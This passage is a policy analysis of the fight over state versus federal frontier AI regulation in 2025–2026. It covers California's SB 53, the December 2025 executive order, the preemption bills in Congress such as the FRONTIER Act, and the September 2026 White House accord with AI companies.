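The vote doesn't show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate frontier AI. A senator who favored a single federal standard could have opposed the moratorium because it did not provide one. Others may have been thinking about children's safety or states' rights in general. The Senate's refusal to preempt state laws also doesn't establish that any particular law is wise.

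### The December 2025 order and SB 53

After failing to get Congress to ban state AI laws, the administration tried to discourage them with its existing powers. Executive Order 14365 assigned tasks to several agencies, and some of those tasks relate much more directly to SB 53 than others.

| Who | What Trump told them to do | How it bears on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | It could sue over SB 53, but would need a legal argument that fits |
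| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment | SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, so it is an obvious candidate |
| Commerce Department | Deny states with listed laws some of the money in a federal broadband program | California could lose funds without any court ruling against SB 53 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws | Potentially the most direct threat |
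| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when federal law on deception preempts state laws that make models alter truthful outputs | Little, because SB 53 doesn't regulate what models say |
| Two presidential advisers | Draft a law for Congress that preempts conflicting state laws | It could end SB 53 if Congress passed it |

Trump told the advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centers and AI computing infrastructure, or state governments' use of AI. He made no exception for laws on catastrophic risk.

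Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on time, on 9 January 2026, in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*. But the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) wrote in June that Commerce had still not published its list, which was due by 11 March. The delay held up the FCC, which has 90 days to open its proceeding once the list appears.

The list would not invalidate any law by itself. The law firm Baker Botts noted in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* that the Justice Department would have to sue and persuade a court to block a law, which could take months or years. An FCC standard would have more force, but Congress gave the FCC power over communications by wire and radio, which probably doesn't cover training an AI model.

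Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* described this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December order. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that Colorado's was the only state AI law Trump had singled out in the order, so the choice was unsurprising.

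The federal argument against Colorado would not work against SB 53. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues explained in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the Justice Department claimed Colorado was violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making developers discriminate. SB 53 has no rules about discrimination. A challenger would more likely argue under the First Amendment that California can't force a company to publish its views about catastrophic risk. That argument is plausible, but much of what SB 53 requires is factual information about the company's own product and practices, which governments often require businesses to disclose.

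The Justice Department does not seem to have sued over SB 53, so the order has not led to a court test of the law's validity. The order may still have influenced politicians elsewhere. Colorado later replaced its law with one that Bullock describes as less onerous and friendlier to business.

### Whether a state can do the job

Bullock makes the most careful case that states are the wrong regulators, though he also opposes most attempts to override them. He argues that if AI becomes a grave national security matter within the next ten years, it will need serious regulation, and only the federal government has the staff, money and constitutional position to provide it. Building the necessary expertise takes years, so he says the federal government should start now.

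Bullock illustrates the point with Illinois, whose new law requires outside audits of large frontier developers. The developers will choose and pay their own auditors, and the law gives the state no explicit power to issue detailed rules, so auditors will have a reason to compete for clients by going easy on them. Bullock doesn't blame the law's drafters. He thinks Illinois, even at its best, could manage far less regulation of this kind than the federal government could at its worst.

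SB 53 has a similar weakness because it sets no minimum quality for safety frameworks. According to Bullock, xAI complies with a general document that contains much less information than its competitors' frameworks, and California has no realistic way to demand more.

Defenders of state action can reply that this compares California with a federal regulator that did not exist. In 2025 Californians were choosing between a modest state law and no law. SB 53 also requires fairly little of state officials, because companies write and publish most of the documents. A state that would struggle to license frontier models can still receive incident reports and sue a company that breaks its own published promises.

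The federal advantage also depends on who runs the agencies. Bullock acknowledges that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical about AI safety, so a new federal regime might start badly. Bullock still favors passing a good federal law, because officials could use it later if political pressure grew.

State laws have also helped Congress. Bullock notes that a draft federal bill copied some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53. Trahan, who negotiated that draft, evidently thought California had done competent work. The premise that states can regulate AI competently therefore holds for disclosure, but much less well for judging whether a particular model is safe.

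### The cost of different rules

Industry groups made the uniformity argument against SB 1047 in 2024 without attaching a figure to it. They now have one from Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), who estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035. He counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

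Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) pointed out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. About $561 billion of the total is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects if businesses adopt AI faster. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to the cost of SB 53, which puts no duties on businesses that merely use AI and applies mostly to a handful of very large developers. State laws on hiring or insurance could cost a lot even if a frontier law costs little.

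CCIA has made the same argument against individual states' laws. In May 2026, its state policy manager, Kyle Sepe, asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill, warning that it "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", but Lamont signed it.

Some Democrats share the concern. Representative Scott Peters of California was among the House members who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024. Two years later, consistent with his preference for a federal law over a state one, he sponsored the FRONTIER Act and praised it for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

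Bullock replies that frontier laws don't yet form much of a patchwork. He describes the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical, so a developer can probably write one framework for all three. He worries more about losing the laws that states have yet to write. He expects that as models become more capable and their risks become harder to deny, states will be able to pass laws that would have been politically impossible in 2026. Congress finds it much harder to legislate than states do, so it might leave an outdated federal framework in place for years.

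The same prediction can support the other side, because if states respond to growing risks with stronger laws, those laws will probably differ more than current ones do. New York's regulator already has some power to write detailed rules, and Illinois requires audits that California does not. The cost of differing frontier laws looks low compared with what the companies spend on a model, but nobody can be confident that this will still be true in 2029.

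### The preemption bills of 2026

On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, welcomed the proposal's urgency but added that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". Congress then produced several drafts that offered quite different things in return for the states' powers.

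| Proposal | What states would lose | What would replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Enforcement of most AI-specific laws, for ten years | Essentially nothing |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports, audits and some whistleblower protection |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New obligations on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting | Similar duties, plus a federal power to suspend dangerous models |
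| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | A duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models |
| Planned revision of the FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Full text not yet released |

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the Great American AI Act. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the act would "federalize" SB 53 and similar laws. State attorneys general could receive companies' confidential reports and enforce the federal rules, "so the federal government isn't a single point of failure". Its ban on state laws would end after three years, to make Congress revisit the subject.

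Critics thought the draft took too much power from the states. One safety group told Roll Call, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock called it the best federal framework so far but said that, as written, it would do more harm than good. He expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in the 2012 pork case. The draft might therefore override laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as a Texas ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. He would have accepted a draft that overrode only the state rules it replaced with federal ones.

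The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, came much closer to that. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that are mostly stronger than California's:

- **Who is covered:** A developer would count as large with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A startup living on investors' money could therefore qualify, whereas under SB 53 it escapes the main duties.
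- **Incidents:** Developers would have to report stolen model weights and loss of control, apparently even if nobody was hurt.
- **Audits:** Large developers would need a yearly audit. The very largest would also need a licensed outside body to assess their safety measures continuously.
- **Penalties:** Most fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. SB 53's limit is $1 million per violation.
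- **Emergency orders:** The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first.

In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" in the areas the bill covered. According to the summary, the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, though the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. California's whistleblower protections would probably have survived, because they aren't among the subjects listed. That would have mattered if, as Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on auditing AI companies, was more positive, saying in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases that the narrower preemption and strong auditing rules "should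 inspire confidence".

According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws in exchange for imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models.

Trahan then changed the House bill in the states' favor. On 19 November her office announced that the bill would set a floor, so state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. This would satisfy Newsom's wish for federal standards at least as strong as California's and leave the state free to go further, but it would not give the industry a single set of rules. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

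Anyone who supported SB 53 only because Washington had not acted should be willing to give it up for a federal law like the FRONTIER Act. Refusing that exchange implies a different argument, that states should regulate frontier AI whatever Congress does. Bullock's position is consistent with the argument from federal inaction, because he would trade the state laws for equivalent federal ones but not for vague promises or a broad ban.

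### After the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the signing event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

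The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some in December. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

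The accord goes further than SB 53 on audits, because Wiener had to drop compulsory audits from his bill, but it is weaker in most other respects.

| | White House accord | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The six companies that signed | Every developer above the compute threshold, with heavier duties for those earning over $500 million a year |
| Outside audit | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | None required |
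| Safety rules | Each company sets minimum internal standards | Each large developer publishes a framework and must follow it |
| Reports to government | None among the dated commitments | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments |
| If a company fails to comply | No penalty under the accord | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer |

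A company that signed the accord can hire its auditor late, choose an undemanding one or withdraw, and no official can fine it under the accord. The accord doesn't bind companies that never signed it, and Microsoft, which Brookings counted among the large developers under SB 53, isn't one of the six signatories.

Voluntary commitments can still be useful. Companies that have made a public promise to the president may well keep it, particularly if they expect Congress to legislate should they break it. An external auditor with good access might learn more about a model than California's emergency office will. So the practical gap may shrink in 2027 if the auditors do serious work and someone outside the companies sees the results.

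None of the accord's dated commitments requires a company to report to the federal government, so the accord has not replaced the reports that Biden's order required. The only new reporting requirement in prospect is in the FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed. The act would require developers to report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce.

California could make parts of the accord enforceable. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they use outside assessors, and to follow those descriptions. If OpenAI or Google described its new auditor in its framework and later dismissed the auditor without revising the framework, California's Attorney General could sue, even though the company would have broken no federal rule.
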